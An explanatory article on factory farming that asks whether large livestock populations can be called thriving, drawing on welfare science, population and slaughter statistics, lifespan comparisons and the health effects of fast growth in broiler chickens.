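# Factory farming and whether large livestock populations are thriving

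## What factory farming is and what "thriving" could mean

Factory farming means keeping large numbers of animals close together, indoors or in feedlots, to produce meat, milk or eggs cheaply. A feedlot is a yard where cattle fatten on concentrated feed before slaughter. Factory farming supplies much of the world's chicken, pork and eggs and a smaller share of its beef. Chickens alone outnumber humans by more than three to one, and most factory-farmed animals die young.

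The historian Yuval Noah Harari has given the best-known statement of the puzzle this creates. In *Industrial Farming Is One of the Worst Crimes in History*, Harari (2015) wrote that if numbers are the measure of success, chickens, cows and pigs are the most successful animals ever. In *Were animals the main victims of history*, he added that domesticated cows and chickens are also "among the most miserable creatures that ever lived". The numbers are easy to check, but the claim about misery is a contestable judgement, since many wild chicks starve in their first week. Someone who doubts that farmed animals are among the most miserable can still accept that a species can multiply while its members live badly.

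The puzzle also matters to people who worry about advanced AI. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, from AI Impacts, sets out one argument for that worry, which starts from how humans dominate other animals. A possible reply is that cows and chickens have done rather well under human domination, because humans find them useful and so there are more of them than ever. Whether that reply works depends on what "doing well" means.

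### How farms became factories

Chickens were the first livestock to move indoors. Birds that never see sunlight run short of vitamin D. Once farmers could add the vitamin to feed, they could keep flocks inside all year. Vaccines and antibiotics then made crowding less deadly, grain became cheap, and breeders developed separate lines for meat and eggs.

The change came quickly in Britain. Price guarantees and the Agriculture Acts of 1947 and 1957 encouraged farmers to expand, and rationing ended in 1954. Meat production rose from 762,000 tonnes in 1947 to 1,713,000 in 1960, according to *Ideals and Intensification* (Kirchhelle, 2021), part of a biography of the campaigner Ruth Harrison. By the early 1960s British farmers kept 35 per cent of their laying hens in battery cages and another 50 per cent in indoor houses with litter on the floor. Two-thirds of meat chickens lived in units of more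 than 20,000 birds. Pig farming changed more slowly, and much of its early growth came from outdoor or partly outdoor systems.

Modern farms keep specialised animals. Broilers are chickens bred for meat, and fattening pigs are young pigs raised for pork. The pigs' mothers, the breeding sows, live longer and produce several litters. In many countries they spend pregnancy in gestation crates, which are stalls too narrow for a sow to turn round. Beef cattle often start life at pasture with their mothers and finish it in a feedlot. A dairy cow has to calve to give milk, and on many farms the farmer removes the calf within a day. These lives differ so much that evidence about crated sows does not apply to grazing bullocks.

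### Harrison, Brambell and the theory of thrift

In 1960 British newspapers reported that farmers were producing pale veal by rearing calves in small, dark crates on diets so short of iron that the animals became anaemic. A member of parliament introduced a bill to regulate intensive housing, but it failed because the government did not support it. Harrison, a layperson from London, then spent about three years on *Animal Machines*, a book published in March 1964 with a foreword by Rachel Carson, the biologist who had attacked pesticides in *Silent Spring*. *Animal Machines* described broiler houses, battery cages and veal crates, and closed with a charter of six demands: an end to battery cages and to the new veal systems, and bans on deficient diets, permanent tethering, slatted floors and keeping animals in dim light or darkness.

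The National Farmers' Union replied that Harrison had presented extreme cases as typical. The union had a point, since factory farming was still far from universal in Britain, as Kirchhelle notes. A more interesting defence was the theory, known as thrift, that suffering animals will not grow, so cruelty costs farmers money and they will correct it themselves. Officials at the agriculture ministry believed something close to this. One wrote in an internal minute that animals' health and comfort were measurable by "the simple test of how they thrive: the efficiency of their metabolism".

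Harrison answered that weight gain no longer showed an animal was healthy, because antibiotics let farmers keep sick animals on their feet and growing. She described calves that fattened quickly on a barley diet while suffering from liver damage and pneumonia.

A second gap in the theory is that farmers earn their money by the shed, not by the bird. Suppose a shed holds 20,000 broilers that reach 2.2 kilograms each, which makes 44 tonnes. If the farmer puts in 25,000 instead and crowding limits each bird to 2 kilograms, the shed yields 50 tonnes. Each bird has grown less well, but the farmer is better off unless the extra chicks and feed cost more than the extra six tonnes of chicken bring in. Thrift still has some value as a sign, because sick animals often grow badly, and the British Veterinary Association still considered it a moderately accurate index in 1965. But it is least reliable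 where drugs, diet and crowding weaken the link between growth and health, as they generally do on factory farms.

The ministry at first planned to stay out of the controversy, but letters, sermons and parliamentary questions made that impossible. Within six weeks of the book's publication, the government had announced an inquiry chaired by the zoologist Francis William Rogers Brambell. The committee's report of December 1965 defined welfare as "a wide term that embraces both the physical and mental well-being" of animals, which in effect rejected thrift as the sole test. It also set a minimum standard that an animal should have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. A gestation crate fails this standard because a sow cannot turn round in it. The list later grew into the "Five Freedoms" that many welfare codes still cite. A 1968 Act made it an offence to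 cause livestock unnecessary pain or distress, but it imposed no space requirements and relied heavily on voluntary codes.

### Four things "thriving" could mean

The ministry's official used "thrive" to mean efficient growth. Harari's puzzle turns on a different sense, and there are others.

- Numerical success is thriving by population size, biomass or copies of genes. It belongs to a population or a species, and no single chicken has it.
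- Welfare is how an individual animal's life goes for it, including its health, its feelings and what it is able to do. It comes in degrees and can change from one week to the next.
- A life worth living is one whose good experiences outweigh its bad ones for the animal that lives it. This is a threshold for a whole life, so a pig could go lame for a month and still clear it.
- Control over one's own life is a matter of who decides where an animal goes, whom it mates with, whether it raises its young and when it dies. On a farm the keeper, meaning the more powerful agent that controls a population's breeding, living conditions and death, decides nearly all of this.

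A hypothetical herd shows how far the meanings of "thriving" can diverge. Suppose a keeper fences a valley where 300 wild pigs live and builds sheds, and twenty years later the herd numbers 30,000. Each pig lives for six months on a bare slatted floor. It has plenty to eat and enjoys eating, but it is bored, jostled or sore for most of its waking hours and frightened on its last day. Suppose also that the bad in its life outweighs the good. The keeper decides which boars breed, when piglets leave their mothers and when the pigs are slaughtered.

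Measured by population, this herd of pigs has done a hundred times better than its ancestors. But the pigs have poor welfare, lives not worth living, and no control over anything important. If the keeper builds more sheds and doubles the herd, its numerical success doubles, but no existing pig is better off.

If the pigs had straw, space and company they get on with, their welfare could become good and their lives well worth living, but the keeper would still decide everything. The original 300 ran their own lives and may have had dreadful winters, so autonomy doesn't guarantee a pig's comfort either.

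Slow Boring's *The domestication of people and animals* offers an explanation for how a population can grow without its members faring better. Crowding is the cheapest way to support a very large population, so crowded systems displace roomier ones unless something outside the process stops them. The essay finds the same pattern in human history, where no other species was the keeper. Early farmers outnumbered and displaced hunter-gatherers, although farming had probably lowered the average standard of living. The human population grew from about 2 million in 8000 BC to 1.3 billion in 1870, but ordinary people in 1870 were not much better off. The essay also notes that most people regard that growth as a win, which is a reason not to dismiss numbers too quickly. But they may be valuing the lives themselves, or what came after 1870, neither of which a headcount measures.

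### How scientists judge welfare

In 1997 a European Union scientific committee reviewed the research on sows in gestation crates and found that serious welfare problems persisted "even in the best stall-housing system". In 2001 Australian scientists reviewed much the same research and concluded that crates could meet a sow's welfare requirements. Both reviews were competent. Fraser (2008), in *Understanding animal welfare*, traced the disagreement to what each group counted as welfare. The Australians looked almost entirely at health, injuries, growth and similar measures, on which crated sows did about as well as others. The Europeans also counted fear, frustration and the chance to root and explore.

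The Australian approach rests on biological functioning. *Forensic Use of the Five Domains Model for Assessing Suffering* summarises it as the view that an animal has good welfare when, among other things, it grows well, stays healthy, reproduces and is fairly free of stress. Researchers assess this mainly with animal-based measures, such as lameness, wounds or mortality, rather than facts about the animal's housing. These measures can do a lot of good. Ragnar Tauson and co-workers in Sweden examined hens in cages of different designs and found that steep floors injured their feet and that deep, high feed troughs injured their necks. Their results shaped Swedish and later European rules on cages.

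The account resembles thrift and can go wrong in the same way. In the 1950s the American psychologist Harry Harlow took infant monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth and caged them alone to keep them free of disease. Their physical health was excellent, but they stared into space, circled their cages and rocked with their heads in their hands.

Another account makes natural behaviour the standard. Alex Stolba and David Wood-Gush released pigs on a wooded hillside and watched them root in the soil, lever against fallen logs, build secluded nests before giving birth and dung well away from where they slept. The researchers then designed a commercial pen in which pigs could do all of this. Fewer newborn piglets survived in it than in well-run confinement systems, so some colleagues denied that it had improved welfare. Living outdoors also exposes animals to harms such as parasites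 and bad weather.

The third account defines welfare by how an animal feels. Scientists call its pleasant and unpleasant experiences affective states. These are hard to observe, so researchers study them indirectly. In a preference test, they let an animal choose between options such as two kinds of flooring. They may also make it push a weighted door to reach something, and the weight it will push gives a rough idea of how much it wants the thing. But animals don't always benefit from getting what they want. Fraser mentions Labradors that never go hungry and are likely to develop heart trouble.

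Painkillers can also help show whether an animal's stress comes from pain. Farmers commonly remove calves' horn buds by cutting or with a hot iron. Researchers in New Zealand measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the blood of these calves and found that it rose sharply straight after the procedure. A local anaesthetic prevented this rise, but cortisol rose several hours later, probably because the anaesthetic had worn off and the wound still hurt. Adding a longer-acting painkiller prevented the later rise too. If handling alone had caused the stress, numbing the wound should have made little difference.

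Most welfare scientists treat mammals and birds as sentient, that is, as able to feel pain and pleasure, although a sceptic could still say that the drugs block nerve signals the calf never feels. Several kinds of evidence support the scientists' view. Mammals and birds have nerves that detect injury, as humans do, and they guard wounds, avoid places where something hurt them and work for rewards. Feelings also have a plausible evolutionary use. *Two Domains to Five* (2021) describes them as motivating an animal to escape harm and seek out what benefits it. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, so the case for them relies more on behaviour and on other brain regions with similar functions. All of this evidence is indirect, but nobody observes another human's pain directly either.

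The three accounts compete less than they used to. In 2016, *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* reported wide agreement that functioning and feelings are parts of one system, since illness affects how an animal feels and fear affects its body. *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* (2025) still uses natural living as a benchmark for judging what confinement prevents. But someone who thinks a pig ought to root in soil, even if it would never miss doing so, still disagrees with someone who cares only about how the pig feels, and more experiments on pigs will not resolve that disagreement.

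A further difficulty is how to weigh experiences over time. *Towards an integrated concept of animal welfare* (Reimert, Webb and colleagues, 2023) defines welfare as the balance of pleasant and unpleasant experiences over a period, which may be an hour or a whole life. Over a whole life, this comes close to asking whether the life is worth living. Reimert and colleagues distinguish assessing an animal's surroundings and health, assessing its feelings at a given moment, and adding those feelings up, and they concede that the last two still need much work. Adding feelings up requires deciding how many mild discomforts equal one terror, and whether later pleasure can make up for earlier pain. The Brambell committee had already suggested that prolonged discomfort may matter more than brief, acute suffering, but neither the committee nor the 2023 paper gives a way to calculate how much of one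 equals the other. A scientist can count the lame birds in a shed fairly accurately, but must still judge how much the lameness matters to say whether those birds' lives were good on balance.

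## How many animals there are and how young they die

Livestock have done extraordinarily well by population, which is much easier to measure than welfare. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, about the same as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Since then, the combined weight of humans and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while that of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

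The historical figures for wild mammals rely on limited data. Wild mammals weighed roughly as much as humans and livestock in the 1850s, in large part because of whales. The total weight of marine mammals has fallen from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to about 40 million now, mainly because of industrial hunting, according to *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the Weizmann Institute of Science's announcement of the study. Humans and livestock already weighed four times as much as wild land mammals in 1850, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), from a research site that compiles global statistics, which draws on the same study. Wild land mammals weighed only 50 million tonnes then and weigh about 20 million now, and humans and livestock now weigh about fifty times as much as they do.

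Domesticated mammals, mostly livestock but including pets, make up 59 per cent of the weight of all mammals, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals 5 per cent. Cattle slightly outweigh humans. Farmed pigs weigh about as much as all whales, dolphins, seals and sea otters combined. Poultry weigh about 30 million tonnes, probably more than twice as much as wild birds, though estimates for wild birds range from 5 million to 24 million tonnes.

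Livestock have also more than replaced the wild animals that humans killed off. All land mammals together weighed roughly 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and about 250 million in 1850. The increase since 1850 came from fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and better crops, which let humans feed far more animals than the land used to support. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* objects that the prehistoric figure is very uncertain and that people who cite it tend to ignore this. The objection is fair, but the figure would have to be several times too low for the total not to have risen.

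Those who see large livestock populations as a success can point to more than the number of animals. Keepers feed the animals, vaccinate them, keep predators away and breed replacements when disease strikes. Few wild animals of that size are restocked after an epidemic. An outbreak of swine fever in Asia in 2018 and 2019 led farmers to cull large parts of their herds, and the number of pigs slaughtered worldwide dropped sharply in 2019 and 2020. By 2022 it was rising again.

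### Animals killed and animals alive

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) collects slaughter counts from governments, some of which keep poor records. *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), by Faunalytics, a group that does research for animal advocates, reports an FAO total of 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024. That was 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent in 2024.

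Most livestock slaughtered are chickens. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) cites FAO counts of 73.8 billion chickens, 1.4 billion pigs and 332 million cattle slaughtered in 2021, or about 202 million chickens, 3.8 million pigs and 900,000 cattle a day. By 2023, the annual number of chickens had reached 76.3 billion. These figures exclude the male chicks that egg hatcheries kill soon after hatching because they will never lay eggs. *Factory farming*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that hatcheries kill between 3 and 9 billion of these chicks a year.

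Annual slaughter is easy to confuse with the standing population, which is the number of animals alive at one moment. When a population is neither growing nor shrinking, a simple equation connects the two:

standing population = animals born or hatched each year × average length of life in years

Likewise, if 100 guests arrive at a hotel every day and each stays three nights, 300 people sleep there on any given night.

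If 75 billion chickens hatched each year and each lived 42 days, a typical slaughter age for a broiler, about 8.6 billion would be alive at any one time (75 billion × 42/365). That is only slightly more than the number of humans, although the number hatched each year would be about nine times the human population.

If sheds still held 8.6 billion chickens at a time, farmers would kill 37.5 billion a year if each bird lived 84 days, and about 1.15 billion if each lived seven and a half years. The annual count is so high partly because farmers kill birds young, which lets them raise more in the same shed each year.

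Comparing 75 billion chickens with 8 billion humans mixes a yearly total of chickens with the number of humans alive at one time. About 130 million humans are born each year, so chickens outnumber humans by more than 500 to one in births, but by a far smaller ratio in the number alive.

The number of broilers alive is probably somewhat above 8.6 billion. 80,000 Hours puts it at about 10 billion, with 69 billion slaughtered each year, which implies an average life of 53 days. Slower-growing flocks would explain a longer average. The total for all chickens is less certain. Our World in Data (2026) explains that FAO stock figures depend on governments counting the animals present at one time of year. Those figures give a total of about 24 billion, or roughly three chickens for every human. But 80,000 Hours lists about 10 billion broilers and 7 to 10 billion laying hens, which add up to only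 17 to 20 billion. Breeding birds and backyard flocks may fill part of the gap, or the stock figures may be too high, in which case there could be closer to two chickens for every human.

Dividing the number of animals alive at any time by the number slaughtered each year gives a rough average lifespan. About 1 billion pigs are alive at any time and farmers slaughter about 1.5 billion a year, so the average pig lives about eight months. About 1.5 billion cattle are alive and 0.3 billion are slaughtered each year, which gives an average of about five years. Most beef cattle live much shorter lives than this, because the average includes dairy cows, breeding cows and animals kept for ploughing. These estimates are approximate because slaughter counts leave out animals that die on the farm.

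Which species has been most successful depends on the measure. More than 200 chickens are slaughtered each year for every head of cattle, and 16 are alive at any one time for every head of cattle. But cattle outweigh all poultry by more than ten to one.

The number of animals farmed depends on their size as well as their lifespan. Scherer, Tomasik and colleagues (2017), in *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment*, calculated how many animals it takes to supply a given number of calories. Their averages imply that the same calories take about 35 times as many chickens as pigs and about 160 times as many chickens as beef cattle. People who replace beef with chicken therefore greatly increase the number of farmed animals, even if they eat no more meat.

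Assessing welfare requires both the number of animals killed each year and the number alive at any one time. The total of harms that happen once in a life, such as the journey to the slaughterhouse, depends on the number killed, while the total of lasting harms, such as crowding or a sore leg, depends on the number alive and how long each spends in that state. If a chicken industry doubled the slaughter age and kept the same number of birds alive at any one time, it would halve the number of journeys each year but leave the total time birds spend in crowded sheds unchanged.

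### Slaughter age and potential lifespan

Most farmed animals die very young for their species. The table compares each kind of animal's usual slaughter age with its potential lifespan, which is roughly how long a member of the species can live if nothing kills it early.

| Animal | Usual age at slaughter | Potential lifespan | Share of potential lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler | 42 days | 7.5 years | 1.5% |
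| Veal calf | about 6 months | 20 years | 2.5% |
| Fattening pig | about 6 months | 15 years | 3% |
| Beef cattle | 16 to 30 months | 20 years | 7% to 13% |
| Sow | about 3 years | 15 years | 20% |
| Dairy cow | about 5.9 years | 20 years | 29% |

The potential lifespans come from Scherer and colleagues, who give a range of 5 to 10 years for chickens, with a midpoint of 7.5. These figures are for the species rather than for particular breeds, and a modern broiler grows so fast that it might well not reach 7 years even in a sanctuary.

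Slaughter ages vary between countries and farms. For cattle, the best source is Vernon's *Demographics of cattle movements in the United Kingdom* (2011), which used government records of more than 43 million animals. British cattle deaths clustered at 8 days and at about 16, 24 and 30 months, and veal calves went to slaughter at around 6 months. The cluster at 30 months was partly due to a 1996 government ban on cattle older than that entering the human food supply. The ban was meant to protect people from mad cow disease, and it gave farmers good reason to sell cattle before they reached 30 months.

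The figure for sows is a rough calculation. A sow has her first litter at about a year old. Pregnancy lasts just under four months, and she nurses for three or four weeks before being inseminated again, so later litters come about five months apart. A sow culled after five or six litters is therefore about 3 years old.

Dairy cows live longest, because they have to grow up and calve before they produce milk. *An Empirical Analysis on the Longevity of Dairy Cows* (Vredenberg, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined ten years of accounts from 855 Dutch herds and found that farmers culled cows at 5.87 years on average, usually for poor fertility, udder infections or foot trouble. Averages across industrialised countries range from 4.5 to 6.5 years. *Assessment of Longevity and Lifetime Productivity of Local Cattle Breeds* compared seven breeds in Poland and reports that cows' lives have become drastically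 shorter where milk production is most intensive, and that the local Polish breeds outlived the international ones.

Economics largely determines the age at which broilers are slaughtered, since an older bird eats more feed for each extra gram of meat. But the Dutch herds whose cows lived longer made no more or less money per kilogram of milk than the others. This association across herds can't prove that a particular farmer could keep cows longer at no cost, although it suggests that early culling is less financially necessary than it looks.

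### How long wild animals live

Very few wild animals reach their potential lifespan either, so the table's comparison is not entirely fair to farming. Scherer and colleagues note that buffalo can live for 20 to 23 years but live 4.3 to 6.3 years on average. Warthogs can live for 17 years but live less than 3 on average. Predators, hunger and disease kill most of them long before old age, and many die in infancy.

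Against this baseline, some farmed animals do rather well. A Dutch dairy cow lives about as long as the average wild buffalo, and a sow about as long as the average warthog. But a beef animal lives roughly a third as long as a buffalo, and a fattening pig perhaps a sixth as long as a warthog. Broilers still do very badly, living 42 days, or about 4 per cent of the 3-year life expectancy that Scherer and colleagues use for chickens.

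Buffalo and warthogs are only stand-ins for the wild ancestors of farm animals, though, and figures for wild boar or junglefowl in a particular forest could be quite different.

A more serious problem is that the wild averages count animals from birth and most of the farm ages do not. The buffalo average includes calves that lions catch in their first week. The Dutch figure of 5.87 years covers only cows that joined the milking herd. It leaves out the calves that dairy farmers kill within days of birth because they are male or not worth raising. These killings probably explain much of Vernon's cluster at 8 days. If a farm kills one calf at 8 days old for every cow it culls at 5.9 years, the average life from birth is just under 3 years, well short of the buffalo's.

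Early deaths also lower the average lifespan in egg production. Farmers keep a laying hen for more than a year, but for each hen that hatches, a male chick usually hatches too and dies at a day old. Scherer and colleagues include these chicks in their average lifespan for egg production, which is 0.71 years.

Whether to use the potential or the wild lifespan as the baseline depends on the question. Wild life expectancy is the right baseline for judging whether farmed animals die younger than wild ones, provided both averages start at birth. Broilers and fattening pigs clearly die younger, beef cattle probably do, and it is uncertain whether dairy cattle do.

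To estimate how much life slaughter takes from a particular pig, its potential lifespan, or something a little below it, is a better comparison than the average lifespan in the wild. The pig is healthy, fed and safe from predators, and it has already survived infancy, when wild mortality is high. If its keeper continued to look after it, it would probably live for many more years. Captive animals often outlive wild ones when nobody slaughters them.

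Most farmed animals would never have existed if nobody had farmed them, and neither baseline describes that outcome.

An animal can die young without having lived badly. Scherer and colleagues built three measures of the harm food production does to animal welfare. One leaves out early death, on the grounds that death may be a relief to an animal whose life is full of suffering. On that measure, an extra month in a bad shed makes things worse. The other two count the lost years as a loss. On all three, chicken scored between 29 and 47 times worse than pork per calorie, mainly because it takes many more chickens to supply the same calories. However, the scores for quality of life were crude, based only on the space each animal had for chickens and pigs, and only on days at pasture for cattle.

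### How many live on factory farms

The totals given so far cover every kind of farm, from backyard flocks to sheds of 30,000 birds. No government or international body counts the world's factory-farmed animals, so estimates come from advocates and researchers who combine farm statistics with assumptions.

*Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019), published by the Sentience Institute, a think tank, estimates that 31 billion farmed land animals are alive at any time and that 74 per cent of them, about 23 billion, live on factory farms. Anthis and Anthis warn that the estimate relies heavily on figures from the Worldwatch Institute, whose methods are unclear. Widely quoted shares above 90 per cent usually include farmed fish.

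A World Animal Protection index, announced in the charity's press release *Factory Farming* (2025), put the number of factory-farmed animals at 76 billion in 2020. That figure counts a year's production, so it isn't comparable with the Sentience Institute's 23 billion, which counts animals alive at one moment. A shed that holds 20,000 broilers at a time can produce more than 100,000 in a year.

The two figures also seem to imply different shares. In 2021 farmers slaughtered about 81 billion chickens, ducks, pigs, sheep, goats and cattle, and 76 billion is about 94 per cent of that. Here too turnover explains much of the difference. If a country has 50 broilers in a factory-farm shed and 50 cattle on pasture, half of its animals live on a factory farm. But if farmers replace the broilers eight times a year and slaughter a fifth of the cattle, 400 of the 410 animals slaughtered each year, or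 98 per cent, come from the shed. Broilers are the land animals most likely to live on factory farms, and they are also replaced the fastest, so any yearly count will give a higher share than a count on a single day.

Turnover probably doesn't explain everything. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) makes the rough assumption that 90 per cent of the world's chickens are factory-farmed, which is about 66 billion on the 2021 slaughter figures. Adding every pig and duck in the world brings the total only to about 72 billion. To reach 76 billion, the charity must have either classed more chickens as factory-farmed or included animals that the slaughter figures omit, such as male chicks.

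Definitions of factory farming also differ. The United States comes closest to an official one with the "concentrated animal feeding operation", a farm that confines animals for at least 45 days a year and either exceeds a certain size or, if smaller, meets conditions about water pollution. A medium-sized operation has 300 to 999 cattle or 37,500 to 124,999 chickens. The definition doesn't include floor area, so a roomy barn and a crowded one with the same number of animals are classified the same way.

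Using this approach, the Sentience Institute estimated that 99 per cent of American livestock were factory-farmed in 2022, including more than 98 per cent of pigs and about 75 per cent of cattle. But a steer that grazes beside its mother for months and then spends its last months in a feedlot counts as factory-farmed, just like a broiler that never goes outdoors. Scherer and colleagues cite a figure that only 27 per cent of cattle and buffalo worldwide live entirely on pasture, but many of the rest live on mixed farms that are nothing like a feedlot.

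The estimates support the claim that most farmed land animals live on factory farms, including nearly all of those in the United States. But they are too rough to show whether the world share is 70 or 80 per cent, or whether it has changed since 2019.

### Genes, species and individuals

Harari's remark about successful chickens relies on an evolutionary idea of success. In biology, an individual's fitness is roughly the number of its offspring that survive to breed. A version of a gene succeeds when its copies become more common than those of other versions. The two kinds of success usually go together in the wild, because a gene spreads by helping the animals that carry it, or their relatives, to reproduce.

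A broiler farm holds many chickens, but almost none of them ever breed. Broilers die at about six weeks, and chickens do not start to lay until they are several months old, so the fitness of nearly every broiler is zero. The chicks come from separate flocks of parents, called broiler breeders. One breeder hen can produce well over a hundred chicks, so the parents amount to about 1 per cent of the birds they produce. Fattening pigs rarely breed either, and in most countries farmers castrate the males.

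Few of a breeding animal's offspring go on to breed. A sow may give birth to sixty piglets, but if the number of sows is steady, on average only one of her daughters becomes a breeding sow. The rest of her piglets are slaughtered without reproducing.

A biologist could reply that the genes can still be called successful. Worker honeybees hardly ever reproduce, but their genes spread through the queen, who carries the same ones. A broiler's genes likewise pass to the next generation through the breeding flock. Genes for fast growth have spread across the world because people want to eat the birds that carry them, and by number of copies this is one of the great successes in vertebrate history.

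The reply is correct, but it makes numerical success a less interesting kind of thriving, because a gene has no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for it. A worker bee spends her life feeding and defending her relatives, whereas a broiler contributes to the breeding flock only because people buy its meat.

Success is harder to judge at the level of the species, because for cattle it depends on how biologists classify them rather than on any fact about the animals. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a large wild ox that once ranged across Europe, Asia and North Africa. The last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627. Some biologists classify domestic cattle as a form of the same species, which would mean the aurochs has 1.5 billion living members and is one of the most successful large mammals ever. Others treat cattle as a separate species, which would mean the aurochs is extinct but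 its descendants have prospered.

Some wild ancestors of farmed animals have survived. Wild boar are still common across much of Europe and Asia, and red junglefowl, the main ancestors of chickens, still live in the forests of southern Asia. Domestic pigs and chickens vastly outnumber them. But a junglefowl that reaches adulthood has a fair chance of leaving chicks, which a broiler almost never gets.

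## Broiler chickens: fast growth and its effects

Broilers are so numerous that the welfare of farmed animals as a whole depends largely on theirs. Crowded sheds cause some of their problems, and selective breeding for very fast growth causes others, so a broiler can go lame even in a clean, well-run shed.

### From hatchery to slaughterhouse

A broiler chick hatches in an incubator, weighing about 44 grams, and never meets its mother. Hatchery workers sort the chicks and load them onto lorries. A chick can live off leftover yolk for a day or two, but *Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) lists cold, hunger, thirst and handling among the main threats at this age. The paper is the official opinion of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the European Union scientific advice on farm animals.

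The chicks go to a shed and stay there until slaughter. *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type* (Baxter, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes sheds in Northern Ireland that are 73 to 85 metres long and about 20 metres wide, each stocked with 21,500 to 28,000 birds. Wood shavings or straw pellets, known as litter, cover the floor. Farmers may add fresh litter but normally clear the floor only after the flock has gone, so the birds live on a growing mixture of litter and droppings. The Northern Ireland sheds belonged to a higher-welfare scheme and had windows, perches and straw bales, which many standard sheds lack.

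Farmers keep the lights on almost all the time for the first few days so that chicks find the feed and water. EU rules then require at least six hours of darkness a day, but farmers may shorten the dark period again just before slaughter. The farms in Northern Ireland cut it to one hour.

Stocking density is the live weight of birds per square metre of floor. The EU allows up to 42 kilograms if a farm meets certain conditions, the British codes allow 39, and most British supermarkets set a limit of 38 (Rayner, Newberry and colleagues, 2020, *Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare*). At 42 kilograms, 19 birds weighing 2.2 kilograms each share a square metre, and each bird has less floor space than the area of a sheet of A4 paper.

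A shed becomes more crowded as the birds grow. Sixteen newly hatched chicks weigh less than a kilogram in total, but six weeks later they weigh about 40 kilograms. Many farmers therefore thin the flock, sending some of the birds to slaughter early. One of the sheds in Northern Ireland started with 21,500 chicks on 1,324 square metres. If all of them had stayed until they weighed 2.5 kilograms, the density would have reached about 40 kilograms per square metre, well over the scheme's limit of 30. Workers therefore removed part of the flock about a week before the rest.

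Farmers withdraw the birds' feed for several hours before slaughter. Workers catch the birds by machine or by hand, often holding several at a time by the legs, and pack them into crates. In the trial by Rayner and colleagues, catching and transport took about three and a half to four hours, and two to four birds in every 10,000 arrived dead.

In many slaughterhouses, workers hang conscious birds upside down by their legs from moving shackles, which carry their heads through electrified water. The current should make the birds unconscious before a blade cuts their necks. Other slaughterhouses stun the birds with gas, usually carbon dioxide, before shackling them. Carbon dioxide is unpleasant to breathe. But in *The Better Chicken Commitment*, the Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that estimates how long farmed animals spend in pain, expects well-run systems that raise the gas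 level in stages to substantially reduce the time birds spend in intense pain.

### How breeding changed the bird

Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta measured the effect of breeding on growth in an experiment published in 2014. The university keeps two strains of meat chicken that nobody has selected for growth since 1957 and 1978. The researchers raised 180 chicks of each alongside 180 Ross 308s, the 2005 version of a commercial broiler. All three strains got the same housing and the same modern feed, so the differences in their growth were almost entirely genetic. After 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams.

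The newer birds also needed less feed for each kilogram they gained. Up to 42 days of age, the 2005 strain ate 1.67 kilograms and the 1957 strain used 2.88, though the 1957 figure includes some spilled feed. Feed is one of the main costs of raising a chicken, and American poultry prices rose half as fast as other consumer prices between 1960 and 2004, which benefited people who buy chicken.

Breeders changed the bird's shape as well as its size, because breast meat sells well. At five weeks, breast muscle makes up nearly 18 per cent of a modern broiler's body weight, compared with about 9 per cent in a line unselected since the 1950s, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* (2026).

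### How fast growth makes birds ill

A broiler's legs must carry rapidly increasing weight while the bones are still forming. Riber and Wurtz (2024), in *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, describe several resulting leg problems. Tiny cracks can open in the growing bone and cartilage, where bacteria settle and kill the bone. The cartilage at the top of the shinbone may fail to harden, leaving a soft lump that can bend the leg. In other birds, the legs twist inwards or outwards. A large breast also changes the bird's balance, so even a broiler with sound bones may walk awkwardly.

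A heavy or lame bird spends more time sitting, and the lack of exercise probably weakens its legs further. Sitting also presses its feet, breast and hocks (the joints halfway up its legs) against the litter. Wet litter damages the skin, causing sores that range from small discoloured patches to deep ulcers that can let in infection. Sitting birds also do not scratch at the litter and turn it over, so it stays wet for longer.

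In *Slow and steady wins the race*, Dixon (2020) had to add about 24 kilograms of fresh shavings to each pen of fast-growing birds to keep the floor dry. Pens of a slower breed needed 14 kilograms, even though those birds lived longer. But Baxter and colleagues found no difference in litter between a fast and a slower breed in commercial sheds, so good management can probably prevent some of this damage.

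*Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that breeding has enlarged broilers' muscles faster than the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen, which puts those organs under strain. The heart pumps more blood towards the lungs, but the blood vessels there may be too narrow to take it. Pressure builds up and overloads the right side of the heart, which can eventually fail. Fluid then collects in the bird's belly, a condition called ascites. Other broilers die suddenly of heart trouble without having looked ill.

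Most broilers do not die of heart failure, and *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) cautions against treating it as an inevitable result of fast growth. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that heat causes the average broiler far more suffering than heart disease does, because heat affects many more birds.

Fast growth seems to make broilers lamer even when they weigh the same. One experiment that Riber and Wurtz review compared 13 breeds. Heavier birds were lamer, but birds that took 54 days to reach 2.7 kilograms also walked markedly worse than birds that took 81 days to reach the same weight. In another experiment, researchers fed birds of a single fast-growing breed less, which slowed their growth from 66 to 48 grams a day, and they walked better. An unrelated defect of fast-growing breeds is therefore unlikely to explain the lameness.

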